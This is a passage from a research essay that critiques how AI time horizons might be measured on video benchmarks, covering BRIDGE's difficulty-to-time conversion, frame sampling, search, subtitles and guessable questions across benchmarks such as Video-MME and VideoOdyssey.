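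Even so, no choice of speed gives a single conversion from video length to human time when a benchmark mixes counting with finding brief events. The long video in the table is 60 times the length of the short clip, but counting takes about 30 times as long and finding a brief event only about four times as long. On the doubling scale of a horizon curve, going from one minute to 60 is almost six doublings of video length, but about five doublings of human time for counts and about two for brief events. Somebody would have to sort the questions by the kind of search they require.

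The earlier check of Greenblatt's guess left out search time, which we can now add using the formula. Watching the median amount of evidence in Video-MME's long split takes 7.4 minutes at double speed. With this much evidence, a person would probably also have to scan the entire video. For a video of average length, that takes another 4.1 minutes at ten times normal speed. With half a minute for answering, the total is 12 minutes, or 29% of the running time. Greenblatt's range, scaled down to the same video, is about 3.4 to 6.9 minutes. People who settle for a likely answer before seeing all the evidence would come closer to that range.

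### BRIDGE and the difficulty of a task for models

Sorting Video-MME's 2,700 questions by hand would be slow. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't require anyone to look at the tasks. It infers each task's difficulty from which AI models can do it, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks whose human times are known.

Liu and colleagues started with a table of whether each model succeeded at each task. It combined METR's 170 timed tasks with four other benchmarks, which cover software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench), professional work (GDPval) and cybersecurity challenges (Cybench). METR had run each model several times per task, so Liu and colleagues counted a METR task as solved if the model succeeded in at least half of its runs. The table had results for 51% of model-task pairs.

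They then fitted a model from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for educational tests. It gives the probability that an AI model solves a task as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the AI model, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. Fitting all the results together means that a failure by a strong model counts as better evidence of difficulty than a failure by a weak one. A plain success rate ignores this, which is a serious flaw when different models have attempted different tasks.

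The resulting difficulties have no unit, and adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore used METR's tasks to fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26. If a task with difficulty 0 takes people ten minutes, a task with difficulty 2 takes 51 minutes. The line gives a time estimate for any task that models have attempted, even if no person has tried it.

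The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's human times, but those times range from about a second to 30 hours, so the remaining 19% still allows large errors. If the times were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, an estimate for a single task would typically be wrong by a factor of about four.

Liu and colleagues checked the method against human times from two benchmarks they had not used to fit the line. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The median estimate rose from band to band, and the estimates matched the bands better than plain success rates did. For Cybench, they compared the estimates with first-solve times, which measure how long it took until someone solved each challenge in a competition. The estimates explained 45% of the variation in those times, and 92.3% of the estimates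 were between half and twice the recorded time.

The Cybench result is weaker than the 92.3% suggests. If almost all errors are smaller than a factor of two and more than half of the variation is unexplained, the recorded times can't have varied much. Assuming that both figures refer to logarithms of times and that the errors are roughly normal, guessing the same typical time for every task would have been within a factor of two for about 80% of them. Liu and colleagues also left out every Cybench task that no model solved, because they couldn't estimate its difficulty from the results. This was reasonable, but it means the method has no reliable times for the hardest tasks, which are needed to measure stronger models later.

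Liu and colleagues used these estimated times to find that the best models of 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every six months. Both figures are close to METR's, which they call independent validation. It is partly independent because most of the model results come from sources other than METR, but the conversion to human time is based entirely on METR's tasks.

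### Why video would break the conversion

A chart could not usefully compare video with software if BRIDGE were applied to video in the easiest way, which is to add a video benchmark's results to the table and keep the line fitted to METR's tasks. BRIDGE gives each AI model a single ability and converts it to minutes to get the model's 50% time horizon, so the horizon for video would equal the horizon for software whatever the video results were. If a model had weak vision, its failures would make the video questions look more difficult, and their estimated human times would be longer, but its video horizon would still match its software horizon.

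SOMA shows how wrong those times could be. The best model on SOMA answered 50.0% of the questions correctly. If that model's software horizon were two hours, BRIDGE would estimate that a typical SOMA question takes a human about two hours, about 35 times the 3.4 minutes the evaluators took. Correcting for guesses would widen the gap. BRIDGE's formula lets the probability of success fall to zero instead of the chance level, so lucky guesses make the questions look easier than they are.

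Researchers could instead estimate a separate ability for video and fit a new line to timed video questions. This might work, but it would require a set of video questions with individual human times, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Those times would also have to predict which questions models get wrong, as human times did for METR's software tasks.

Using model performance to estimate human time, and then using that time to measure models, has a deeper problem. Suppose that two questions each take a person one minute, but a model answers one correctly 80% of the time and the other only 20%, perhaps because the second depends on a quick movement that falls between the frames it receives. If both questions have a discrimination of 1, close to the 1.10 that Liu and colleagues report for GDPval, their difficulties differ by 2.8 units, and BRIDGE would estimate that the second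 takes people nearly ten times as long. If a later model receives more frames per second and answers the second question because the frames capture the movement, its horizon rises as if it could do much longer work, although it has only become able to detect something a person would notice at once.

Times estimated from model failures also can't be used to check whether models do worse on tasks that take people longer, because the method assigns longer times to the tasks models fail. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem on METR's tasks, where people supplied the times, and their close fit is evidence that the relationship holds for software. On a benchmark without measured times, the relationship is an assumption. Excluding the model being tested when estimating question difficulty would help a little, but models tend to share weaknesses. For example, models that all receive one frame per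 second will all miss the same quick movement.

### Timed examples as anchors

*Think Fast*, another method from 2026, avoids this circularity because its reference times come from people and its estimates don't depend on whether AI models can solve an item. It collected 733 human attempts, 495 of them successful, and used timed examples as anchors for estimating how long other items take. A new item that looks harder than a two-minute example and easier than a five-minute one should take between two and five minutes.

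This approach suits video better than BRIDGE does, provided that the anchors are video questions. An estimator can't learn how long people take to find a scene in an hour of footage from how long they take to fix software or solve a puzzle. The anchors would have to cover short and long videos, and include questions about brief events, things that never happen and counts across the whole video, all under the same viewing conditions. The estimator would also need more than the wording of the question. An estimator given only "What colour is the car that hits the fence?" can't tell whether the car appears in the second minute or the fiftieth, or whether the crash is easy to spot at ten times normal speed.

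Using an AI model to make the estimates would save labour, but its estimates would need checking against people. As a comparison for BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a description of each task and reference points for tasks of different difficulty, and asked how many minutes an expert would need. On Cybench, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together and didn't separate the longer tasks well.

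Errors like these are easier to fix than the ones BRIDGE would make on video, because a few measured times can reveal them. If an estimator is typically wrong by a factor of two on a single question, timing people on 50 randomly chosen questions from one length split would show how much too high or too low the estimates for that split are on average, with a standard error of about 10%. Researchers would have to repeat this for each split, because an estimator that is right about one-minute clips but three times too high for hour-long videos would otherwise distort the curve as video length does.

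## Whether longer videos make harder questions

Estimating a time horizon only works if models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Without human completion times to test this on video, researchers have mostly checked whether accuracy falls with the length of the video or of the evidence needed to answer. In models from 2024, accuracy fell only gently. Some newer benchmarks show steeper declines, but question type, frame density and the difficulty of finding the right moment often change with length, and any of these can lower accuracy.

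### Gentle declines in models from 2024

Without subtitles, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Video-MME fell from 81.7% on short videos to 67.4% on long ones, which last about 30 times as long. Accuracy dropped about three points with each doubling of length, and the rate was nearly the same from short to medium as from medium to long. The other strong models that Fu and colleagues tested lost between 14 and 18 points in total. Some weaker models lost less, partly because they started closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Video-LLaVA, for example, fell from 45.3% to 36.2%.

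Length mattered even less on two other benchmarks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which left video out of its main results. On LVBench, a benchmark of very long videos, length barely affected success. On LongVideoBench, whose videos last from 8 seconds to an hour, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped only 10% from the shortest split to the longest, or one to two points per doubling. Models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

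The questions in these benchmarks may not require much viewing. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a person would have to watch without a break to answer the questions in various benchmarks. The average was 4.1 minutes for LVBench, where videos average 68 minutes, and 0.7 minutes for LongVideoBench, where videos average 8 minutes. If a question about an hour-long video depends on less than a minute of it, the rest of the video makes the question harder only by adding footage to search through.

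METR tested this explanation on CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the video segments needed for each answer. The public leaderboard doesn't divide scores by length, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with the benchmark's official code. The model scored 48.7%, close to the 48.4% on the leaderboard. METR estimated that its success rate fell by 0.87 percentage points with each doubling of evidence length, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.06 points to a gain of 0.32. At the estimated rate, a hundredfold increase in evidence would lower the score by 5.8 points. The interval for that change runs from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 2.2, so evidence length may have no effect. Even the largest loss in that range would be well below the slope METR requires for a time horizon.

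This is good evidence that irrelevant footage was not hiding a strong relationship on CG-Bench, but weaker evidence about video in general. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and it got about half the questions wrong. He and colleagues also estimate that CG-Bench questions require an average of only 0.3 minutes (18 seconds) of continuous viewing, in videos that average 27 minutes. METR was therefore mostly comparing questions that depend on a few seconds of footage with questions that depend on somewhat more, and few can have required following a story for half an hour.

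### Steeper declines on newer benchmarks

The steepest decline comes from *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 videos, each with one question that depends on a brief event, such as a ball changing direction or an element of a computer screen flashing. In a sample of 300 videos, the median event lasted 0.54 seconds. Of the 34 models they tested, many of them from 2026, Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest, at 39.6%. People scored 84.3% on a sample of the questions.

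| Video length | Number of videos | Average accuracy of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 s | 190 | 18.5% |
| 5–10 s | 363 | 21.5% |
| 10–20 s | 237 | 22.0% |
| 20–60 s | 169 | 17.0% |
| 1–3 min | 20 | 12.0% |
| Over 3 min | 21 | 4.2% |

Accuracy doesn't fall until videos pass 20 seconds. Seed-2.0-Pro stayed above 41% up to that length, then scored 33.7% on videos of 20 to 60 seconds. It correctly answered only one of the 21 questions about videos over three minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got one right, and Qwen3.5-27B got none.

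Such low scores are unlikely to be bad luck. A model with a true accuracy of 33.7% would get at most one of 21 questions right about once in 500 tests. But a group of only 21 videos can easily differ from the rest in more than length. Liu and colleagues warn that the groups differ in their tasks and content, and they treat the results for the two longest groups as indicative only. The table is therefore better evidence that models struggle with these particular longer videos than that three minutes is a threshold.

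Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues (2026) found a very different pattern in *Minerva-Ego*, which has 1,160 five-option questions about first-person videos of people working in kitchens. The videos last from 10 seconds to 75 minutes. Most of the models, which date from 2025, generally became less accurate only on videos longer than an hour. The evidence for that decline therefore comes from a narrow range of lengths, 60 to 75 minutes.

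The models in this test were also already too inaccurate for their scores to fall much. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40.1%, compared with 27.5% when it received no frames and 91.8% for people. A flat line at this level may mean that the models could not reliably answer the questions about short videos either.

VideoOdyssey is the most direct test of whether questions get harder when they require more viewing, because its 100 videos all last more than an hour and its questions require anywhere from seconds to hours of viewing. For each question, annotators recorded the continuous evidence length, which is the length of unbroken video a person must watch to be sure of the answer. This includes stretches where nothing relevant happens. For example, if the question is how often a man appears in surveillance footage, the time between his appearances counts.

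On the 1,618 questions that depend on images alone, He and colleagues found that most models did best when the continuous evidence was shorter than three minutes and got worse as it got longer. However, GPT-5.2 did not decline severely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved steadily until the evidence exceeded an hour. On a second set of questions, which require both images and sound, accuracy fluctuated without a consistent trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models on the image questions, at 56.3%, while people scored 84.4%.

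He and colleagues also tested a smaller set of 150 questions, partly to see whether a system that searches the video would do better. The group sizes below follow from the published percentages.

| Continuous evidence length | Questions | GPT-5.2 | Search system using GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 s | 48 | 56.3% | 64.6% |
| 30 s to 3 min | 37 | 48.7% | 51.4% |
| 3–15 min | 25 | 56.0% | 48.0% |
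| 15–60 min | 20 | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Over 60 min | 20 | 35.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy hardly changes up to an hour of evidence, and the drop after that is uncertain. It answered 7 of the 20 questions with the longest evidence correctly, and three more correct answers would have matched its accuracy on the previous group. The search system's accuracy declines more steadily, from 31 correct answers out of 48 to 8 out of 20.

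### How many frames a model receives

Part of the apparent effect of length comes from how researchers feed videos to models. Many models accept only a fixed number of still frames, so a longer video leaves larger gaps between frames. Video-MME shows how much these gaps can vary. The last two columns of this table give the loss of accuracy without subtitles, in percentage points.

| Model | Frames per video | Average gap: short / medium / long | Short to medium | Medium to long |
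|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 10 | 8 s / 52 s / 4.1 min | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 10 | 8 s / 52 s / 4.1 min | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| VILA-1.5 | 8 | 10 s / 64 s / 5.1 min | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 384 | 0.2 s / 1.3 s / 6.4 s | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | varies with length | 1 s / 1 s / 2 s | 7.4 | 6.9 |

The accuracy of GPT-4V and InternVL fell mostly between short and medium videos, and hardly at all between medium and long ones. Once frames are nearly a minute apart, a model has probably already missed most brief events, so larger gaps make little further difference. The frames still show things that last, such as the setting or the general subject. VILA doesn't fit this explanation, because it received even fewer frames and its accuracy kept falling.

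Gemini 1.5 Pro's results are more informative because Fu and colleagues gave it one frame per second for both short and medium videos. Its accuracy was still 7.4 points lower on the medium videos. Wider gaps between frames can't have caused that drop, so something else about the longer videos or their questions must have caused it.

The events in Moment-Video are so brief that a model can miss them if its frames are even a second or two apart. In the tests by video length, Liu and colleagues sampled eight frames per second for Qwen3.5-27B but capped the total at 128. Videos longer than 16 seconds exceed the cap, so their 128 frames are spread over the full length. In a three-minute video, the frames are 1.4 seconds apart, and an event lasting 0.54 seconds has a 38% chance of appearing in any of them. In the longest video, which lasts 9 minutes 20 seconds, the chance is 12%. The questions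 about longer videos were therefore often impossible for this model to answer from the frames it received.

More frames help some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy on Moment-Video rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, but was slightly lower at eight and sixteen. On Minerva-Ego, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 40.1% with 64 frames to 49.8% with 1,024. But models also get questions wrong when they seem to have the frames they need. Two people checked the frames that four open models received at eight frames per second and judged that 278 to 291 of 300 questions were answerable from them. The models answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

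Giving a model a fixed number of frames can also make questions with longer evidence easier for it. In VideoOdyssey, the commercial models received 128 frames from videos that average 109 minutes, or one frame every 51 seconds. A 15-second piece of evidence has a 29% chance of appearing in at least one frame, while a 15-minute stretch appears in about 18. The longer stretch is more work for a person, but the model receives frames that show it. This could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro improved as the evidence grew. It also means that accuracy can stay flat as evidence gets longer because the extra work and the better frame coverage offset each other.

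He and colleagues tried to separate these effects by giving several models only the relevant stretch of video. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points when that stretch was shorter than 30 seconds, but often stayed the same or fell when it was longer than 15 minutes. They conclude that models have trouble both finding short evidence and reasoning over long evidence.

This is plausible, but cutting the video also changes the gaps between frames. If a model still received 128 frames, they would be a quarter of a second apart in a 30-second stretch and 28 seconds apart in an hour-long one. The large gain for short evidence might then come as much from having frames closer together as from an easier search, and the decline for long evidence might come from having them further apart. A fair test would keep the number of frames per second constant, which would take a lot of compute for an hour of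 video but is possible for models that accept long inputs.

### Finding the moment

A model can receive every frame it needs and still overlook them among thousands of others. A longer video contains more places to look and more scenes that resemble the right one. Suppose each minute of irrelevant footage has a 1% chance of containing something the model mistakes for its target. The model would avoid every such mistake 99% of the time in a one-minute video but only 55% of the time in an hour-long one. The longer video would make the question harder even though answering it required no more reasoning once the model had found the scene.

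Liu and colleagues found signs of this difficulty when they asked three models when the relevant events happened. The models located all the necessary events for at most 10% of the questions. When they did, their accuracy was 13 to 16 percentage points higher. Finding the events may not have caused the better answers, because events that are easy to find may also be easy to understand.

Helping models search a video has produced modest gains and some losses. When Nagrani and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro frames chosen to show the objects relevant to each question, its accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.4%. They used human annotations to choose the frames, so a real search would probably do worse. The search system tested in VideoOdyssey scored 8 points higher than GPT-5.2 when the evidence was shorter than 30 seconds, but 5 to 8 points lower when it lasted between 3 and 60 minutes. VideoOdyssey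 attributes the losses to the system extracting separate moments, which breaks up a chain of events. The system also used a different model, o4-mini, for its reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

Search affects time horizons because it takes people time too. Under the earlier assumptions, a person who scans at ten times normal speed needs about 1.1 minutes to answer a question about a brief event in an average short Video-MME video, and 3.1 minutes in an average long one. Human time therefore doubles only one and a half times, while video length doubles nearly five times. If all the questions were about brief events, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14.3-point loss would amount to more than nine points per doubling of human time, compared with three per doubling of video length. If they all required counting across the whole video, the loss would be between three and four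 points per doubling of human time.

A weak correlation with video length is therefore compatible with a fairly strong correlation with human time. METR acknowledges this possibility but says it could not find a readily available source of human times to test it. The nearly flat line on CG-Bench doesn't answer the question either, because evidence length doesn't include the time a person spends searching the video for the evidence.

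### Different questions for different lengths

People tend to ask different kinds of questions about a two-minute clip than about a film. In Video-MME, questions about short videos are mainly about perception, such as recognising an object or an action, while questions about long videos mainly require reasoning about time. The answer options also get longer, from 17 words per question in the short split to 31 in the long one. Gemini's score drops 14.3 points from the short split to the long one, but the kinds of question change as well as the video length.

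The same problem affects comparisons by evidence length. In VideoOdyssey, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% on counting questions and 61.5% on summary questions, and both types can require a long stretch of video. A group with more counting questions and fewer summary questions will therefore look harder, whatever its evidence length. Working out how much of a trend comes from the mix of question types requires scores for each type within each group.

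Existing benchmarks mostly change the video, the question and the evidence together. Researchers could separate these effects by asking the same question about the same scene and adding more footage around it. If they also kept the frame rate constant, a fall in accuracy would show the effect of search alone. They could then test the effect of lengthening the footage needed to answer, for instance by asking for a count over the first 5, 10 or 20 minutes of the same recording.

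### Does a longer video add steps?

METR suggests a more general reason for the weak effect of length. A long software task may consist of many steps that all have to succeed. If each of n steps independently succeeds with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability qⁿ. With q at 95%, a 10-step task succeeds 60% of the time, a 20-step task 36%, and a 40-step task 13%. The philosopher Toby Ord has made the same observation, and METR notes that it implies an exponential curve instead of the logistic one used for time horizons.

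METR suspects that video questions lack this multiplicative structure. A question might require a model to connect the same three moments whether the video lasts three minutes or an hour. With q at 95%, the model would succeed 86% of the time in both cases. Longer videos would then be harder only because the model has more footage to search and more frames may be missing.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on Video-MME support METR's view better than the benchmark's evidence lengths do. The median evidence length grows from 26 seconds in the short split to 891 seconds in the long one, a 34-fold increase that roughly matches the growth in video length. If Gemini guessed evenly among the four options whenever it did not know the answer, it knew 75.6% of the answers for short videos and 56.5% for long ones. Since 0.756 squared is 0.57, this drop is what one would expect if questions about long videos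 had about twice as many steps, each as reliable as before. With 34 times as many steps, the share of known answers would be 0.756 to the 34th power, which is almost zero, and Gemini would have done little better than guessing on the long videos.

So most of the extra evidence seems to add viewing time without adding many chances to make a mistake. A person may need ten minutes of a documentary to be sure why an expedition failed, but the answer can depend on only two or three facts, which the film may repeat. The estimate of twice as many steps is a rough upper limit in one respect, because it attributes the whole loss to extra steps and none to search, wider gaps or the change in question types.

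METR's explanation for the missing structure is less convincing. METR points out that questions are often the same length, but the wording of a question doesn't determine how many steps it takes to answer. "How many dogs did the walker meet?" can be asked about a one-minute walk or an hour-long one. In the longer walk, the model may have to notice 30 dogs instead of 3 and avoid counting any of them twice. If it handled each dog correctly 95% of the time, it would make no mistakes in 86% of the short walks and 21% of the long ones. Occasionally a missed dog and a double-counted one would cancel out, but the count would still be much less reliable for the long walks.

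Models do especially badly at counting. On VideoOdyssey, the four commercial models scored between 28% and 35% on counting questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People found counting hardest too, though they got 74.3% right. On Moment-Video, Seed-2.0-Pro scored 31.1% on counting and 47.1% on describing an action. Most of the videos there last less than 20 seconds, so a model can fail at counting even when there is little footage to search. These scores fit a multiplicative structure, but proving it would require showing that accuracy falls as the number of things to count rises.

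Some questions that seem to require an hour of attention can be divided into short pieces. In 2024, the best competition entry on 1h-walk VQA, which uses hour-long videos of city walks, answered 44.07% of the questions correctly (26 of 59). *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 78.0% (46 of 59) a year later. The two leading teams had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe short segments of each video and then reason about the question. Better models may account for much of the improvement, but the approach also turns one long viewing task into many short ones that could run in parallel, which means the task isn't long by METR's standard.

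Software tasks have another advantage over video that doesn't depend on the number of steps. Programmers take longer on difficult problems, so the time partly measures difficulty. METR found a strong relationship between time and model success on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and suspects that the hard problems there are harder in ways other than being longer. Video length can't reflect difficulty in this way because it is fixed before anyone writes a question about the video.

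Minerva-Ego could test METR's suggestion more directly. Its annotators wrote out the numbered steps they took to reach each answer, with an average of 6.3 timestamps per question. If accuracy falls steadily with the number of steps among videos of similar length, video questions can have the multiplicative structure that makes long software tasks hard, and benchmark developers could choose questions that take more steps.

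## Subtitles, guessable questions and other shortcuts

A model can sometimes answer a question about a video without watching the part that shows the answer, by reading the subtitles, inferring the answer from a single frame or guessing from the wording of the options. People can use many of the same shortcuts to finish faster. Shortcuts can therefore change both the model accuracy and the human completion time used to estimate a time horizon, and they may affect long videos more than short ones.

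### Subtitles and video length

On Video-MME, subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points on long videos and by less than 3 on short ones, which halved the gap between them. Fu and colleagues suggest that subtitles help more on long videos because these come with more reasoning questions, for which the speech is useful. Long videos also contain far more speech, with transcripts averaging about 6,500 words, compared with 200 for short ones.

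The effect depends heavily on the subject of the video. Each cell below gives Gemini's accuracy on short videos, then on long ones.

| Category | Without subtitles | With subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 78.3% → 73.4% | 83.3% → 83.0% |
| Sports competition | 76.7% → 58.3% | 79.3% → 77.5% |
| Film and television | 80.8% → 70.1% | 86.7% → 71.4% |
| Artistic performance | 86.7% → 63.3% | 87.6% → 70.0% |
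| Life record | 88.1% → 65.1% | 86.6% → 74.6% |
| Multilingual | 76.7% → 70.8% | 86.7% → 87.5% |

With subtitles, the decline almost disappears for sport and knowledge but gets steeper for film and television. This is probably because commentators describe what happens in a match, while characters in a film rarely describe what is on screen. Each score covers only part of a split, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 19-point gain on long sports videos is too large to dismiss.

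*DATAVISTA* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on videos that explain statistics with animated charts and narration. The videos last from 28 seconds to 15 minutes, and the models received 50 frames from each. Without subtitles, GPT-5 scored 59.4% on videos longer than nine minutes, 8.9 points below its score on the shortest group. With subtitles it scored 66.9%, and the gap shrank to 1.4 points. The score on the shortest videos works out to 68.3% in both cases, so the gap shrank only because the model did better on the long ones. Fifty frames spread over nine minutes are almost 11 seconds apart, and subtitles can supply some of what happens in between.

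Even within one benchmark, models tested "with subtitles" can receive very different amounts of text. Fu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro all the subtitles, but gave other models only the lines that matched their sampled frames. GPT-4V, with ten frames, therefore received only ten lines, even for an hour-long video. Adding subtitles raised its score on the long split by 3.4 points, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o, which received 384 frames. The published scores with subtitles also include 468 questions about videos that have no subtitles.

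A transcript can be almost as useful to a model as the pictures. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, on the 2,232 Video-MME questions that have subtitles.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 frames at full resolution | 56.2% |
| Transcript only | 61.6% |
| 256 frames at a quarter of the resolution | 63.1% |
| 256 frames and subtitles | 73.1% |

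The model did better with the transcript alone than with 16 sharp frames. Some of the correct answers in the 61.6% will be lucky guesses, but the score is still far above chance.

People benefit from a transcript because they can search it. Kwa estimated that the one long-video question he had looked at would take about three minutes with a searchable transcript and an unknown amount longer without one. Reading the whole transcript would save much less time. At 240 words a minute, the average transcript in the long split takes 27 minutes to read, and the average video takes 41 minutes to play. So the saving depends on whether the question contains a word that someone says near the answer. Searching for "budget" may find the moment a speaker announces one, but a transcript is little help with a question about the colour of a car that nobody mentions.

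### The dispute over the fair condition

A commenter on Kwa's chart objected that his plan to leave out subtitles was unnatural, because both people and models could transcribe the video with simple speech-to-text software.

Subtitles make it hard to tell how well a model sees, which is the case for removing them. Dong and colleagues had this problem when they compared two ways of choosing frames for Qwen3-VL-4B. Without subtitles, their own method was 2.2 points more accurate than the simpler one, a statistically significant difference. With subtitles, it was 1.0 point less accurate, which could easily be chance. They also point out that subtitles take up space in the model's input. For the longest tenth of transcripts, the text alone uses more than the 5,760 tokens (the units of text or image a model processes) that they had allowed for all the frames.

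The commenter's objection is stronger when the aim is to measure useful work. An employee who has to find a decision in a recorded meeting would keep the sound on and use a transcript if there was one. METR's software tasks also let people and models use ordinary tools. But if a model can answer half the questions by reading, a horizon measured with subtitles partly measures reading. Testing with and without subtitles measures different abilities, and a benchmark developer could reasonably report both results.

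Human times and model accuracy have to be measured under the same condition, whichever one researchers choose. As a rough example, under the earlier assumptions about scanning and viewing speeds, a person takes about 51 seconds to answer a question with the median amount of evidence for an average short Video-MME video and 12 minutes for an average long one. Suppose that a searchable transcript cuts the long time to Kwa's three minutes and leaves the short time unchanged. Human time then doubles 1.8 times between the short and long splits instead of 3.8 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro's loss of accuracy per doubling of human time would be as follows.

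| Gemini's accuracy | Human times without a transcript | Human times with a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Without subtitles | 3.7 points | 7.9 points |
| With subtitles | 1.9 points | 3.9 points |

The two matched combinations give almost the same slope, although subtitles halved the decline with video length. The mismatched ones differ by a factor of four. The close agreement is partly luck, since the three-minute figure is one person's estimate for one question. Still, the calculation shows that subtitles can flatten the decline with video length without flattening the decline with human time, because they make the long questions quicker for people too.

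Sound makes it harder still to match human and model conditions. A model that receives only frames is like someone watching with the sound off, and few people would watch a documentary that way. Fu and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.4% on long videos with frames alone, 73.6% with the audio track and 77.4% with subtitles. A person can follow speech at double speed but not at ten times normal speed, so sound helps someone watching a video but does little for someone skipping through it. Xie and colleagues let their human evaluators watch complete videos with sound, while the models in the main comparison received 50 silent frames, with or without subtitles, so the evaluators' times would not have matched either condition even if they had been recorded.

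METR paired Video-MME scores without subtitles with the full length of the video, which matches only a person who watches everything once in silence.

### Questions that need little of the video

Some questions can be answered without subtitles or footage. Researchers look for them with a blind baseline, which gives a model the question and options but not the video. To screen Video-MME, Fu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the text alone and had the annotators revise the questions it could answer. One such question asked for the biggest achievement in 2022 of Argentina's number 10, which football fans would know was winning the World Cup.

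Gemini's blind accuracy on Video-MME is below 15%, well under chance, mostly because of the screening. If annotators revise the questions that one model guesses correctly, the questions left unchanged are those it guesses wrong. Other models guess differently, so Gemini's low score is weak evidence that the questions can't be guessed without the video. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 30.6% blind on the 468 questions without subtitles, slightly better than chance. The screening may also lower Gemini's score when it does see the video, because a guess it falls back on is less likely to be right than a random one.

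EgoSchema went through a similar screening. Mangalam and colleagues discarded every question that a language model guessed without a description of the video, accepting that lucky guesses would remove some good questions. Some clues remained that later models could use. In *Omnia de EgoTempo*, Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini (they name 1.5 Pro in one place and Flash in another) on EgoSchema and on their own benchmark, EgoTempo, which has 500 questions about first-person clips averaging 45 seconds.

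| Input | EgoSchema | EgoTempo |
|---|---|---|
| Question text only | 31.3% | 10.0% |
| One frame from the middle | 50.6% | 9.2% |
| One frame every 10 seconds | 69.8% | 19.0% |
| One frame every 2 seconds | 70.4% | 32.7% |
| One frame per second | 70.5% | 39.1% |

On EgoSchema, one frame was enough to answer half the questions, although the median evidence length is about 100 seconds. Sampling 18 frames from the whole clip, one every ten seconds, gave nearly the same accuracy as sampling 180. A long evidence length therefore doesn't mean a model has to watch for long. For example, a single frame of a person at a workbench may rule out four of the five possible descriptions of what they are doing, even if proving the fifth would require watching much more of the clip.

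EgoTempo's questions depend more on what happens over time, such as how often someone opens the fridge. But two features of the benchmark lower its single-frame score and so exaggerate the contrast with EgoSchema. People and models have to write their own answers, so there are no options to guess from, and Plizzari and colleagues had already removed questions that Gemini could answer from one frame. Going from one frame to one per second raised accuracy by 30 percentage points on EgoTempo and 20 on EgoSchema. Plizzari and colleagues emphasise the ratios, 4.3 and 1.4, which make the difference look larger.

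Video can even lower a model's score. On EgoTaskQA, another first-person benchmark, Gemini scored 57.8% from the text alone, 40.6% with one frame and 54.9% with one frame per second. When asked whether opening something had changed the state of a fridge, it often answered no because the fridge wasn't visible in the frame, although common sense would have given the right answer.

In *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, a survey of models for first-person video, Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) conclude that many systems still rely on appearance instead of reasoning about time. For a time horizon, it also matters whether people can use the same shortcut. If a person can tell what the aluminium foil is for by glancing at one frame, the question takes a few seconds, and a model that answers it the same way has done a task of that length. If only the model can take the shortcut, perhaps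 because it read about the video during training, its success isn't evidence that it can do tasks that take people as long as that question does. Xie and colleagues tried to limit this advantage from training by favouring recent videos, about two thirds of them published in or after June 2025.

Guessable questions distort the fitted curve most when researchers use video length as human time. Suppose that 40% of the questions at every length need no video, and that a model always gets these right. On the other questions, its accuracy falls from 90% for one-minute videos to 30% for hour-long ones, so its 50% time horizon on them would be between 15 and 20 minutes. But its overall accuracy falls only from 94% to 58%, and a curve fitted to those scores would give a horizon of more than 90 minutes.

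Timing people would largely fix this problem if they could answer as soon as they were sure. The guessable questions would then take about half a minute each and move to the short end of the curve, however long the video is. Making people watch the whole video first would hide the problem again.

### Clues in the answer options

A model can sometimes guess the answer from the options even when the question alone isn't enough. On DataVista, five leading models averaged 48.0% on questions about narrative and design when they saw only the question and options. Adding frames raised this to just 53.1%. Xie and colleagues had already used Gemini-3-Flash to remove questions it could answer from the text, and had written the wrong options carefully. For instance, the options for questions about a video's quality are all equally positive, so a model can't pick the most flattering one. For questions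 about numbers, at least one wrong option is close to the right value.

Video-MME avoids two of the simplest clues to the correct answer, its length and its position. Correct answers average 5.5 words, compared with 5.7 for all options, so choosing the longest option shouldn't help much. The correct answer is almost equally likely to be in any position, and always picking B would score 27.2%.

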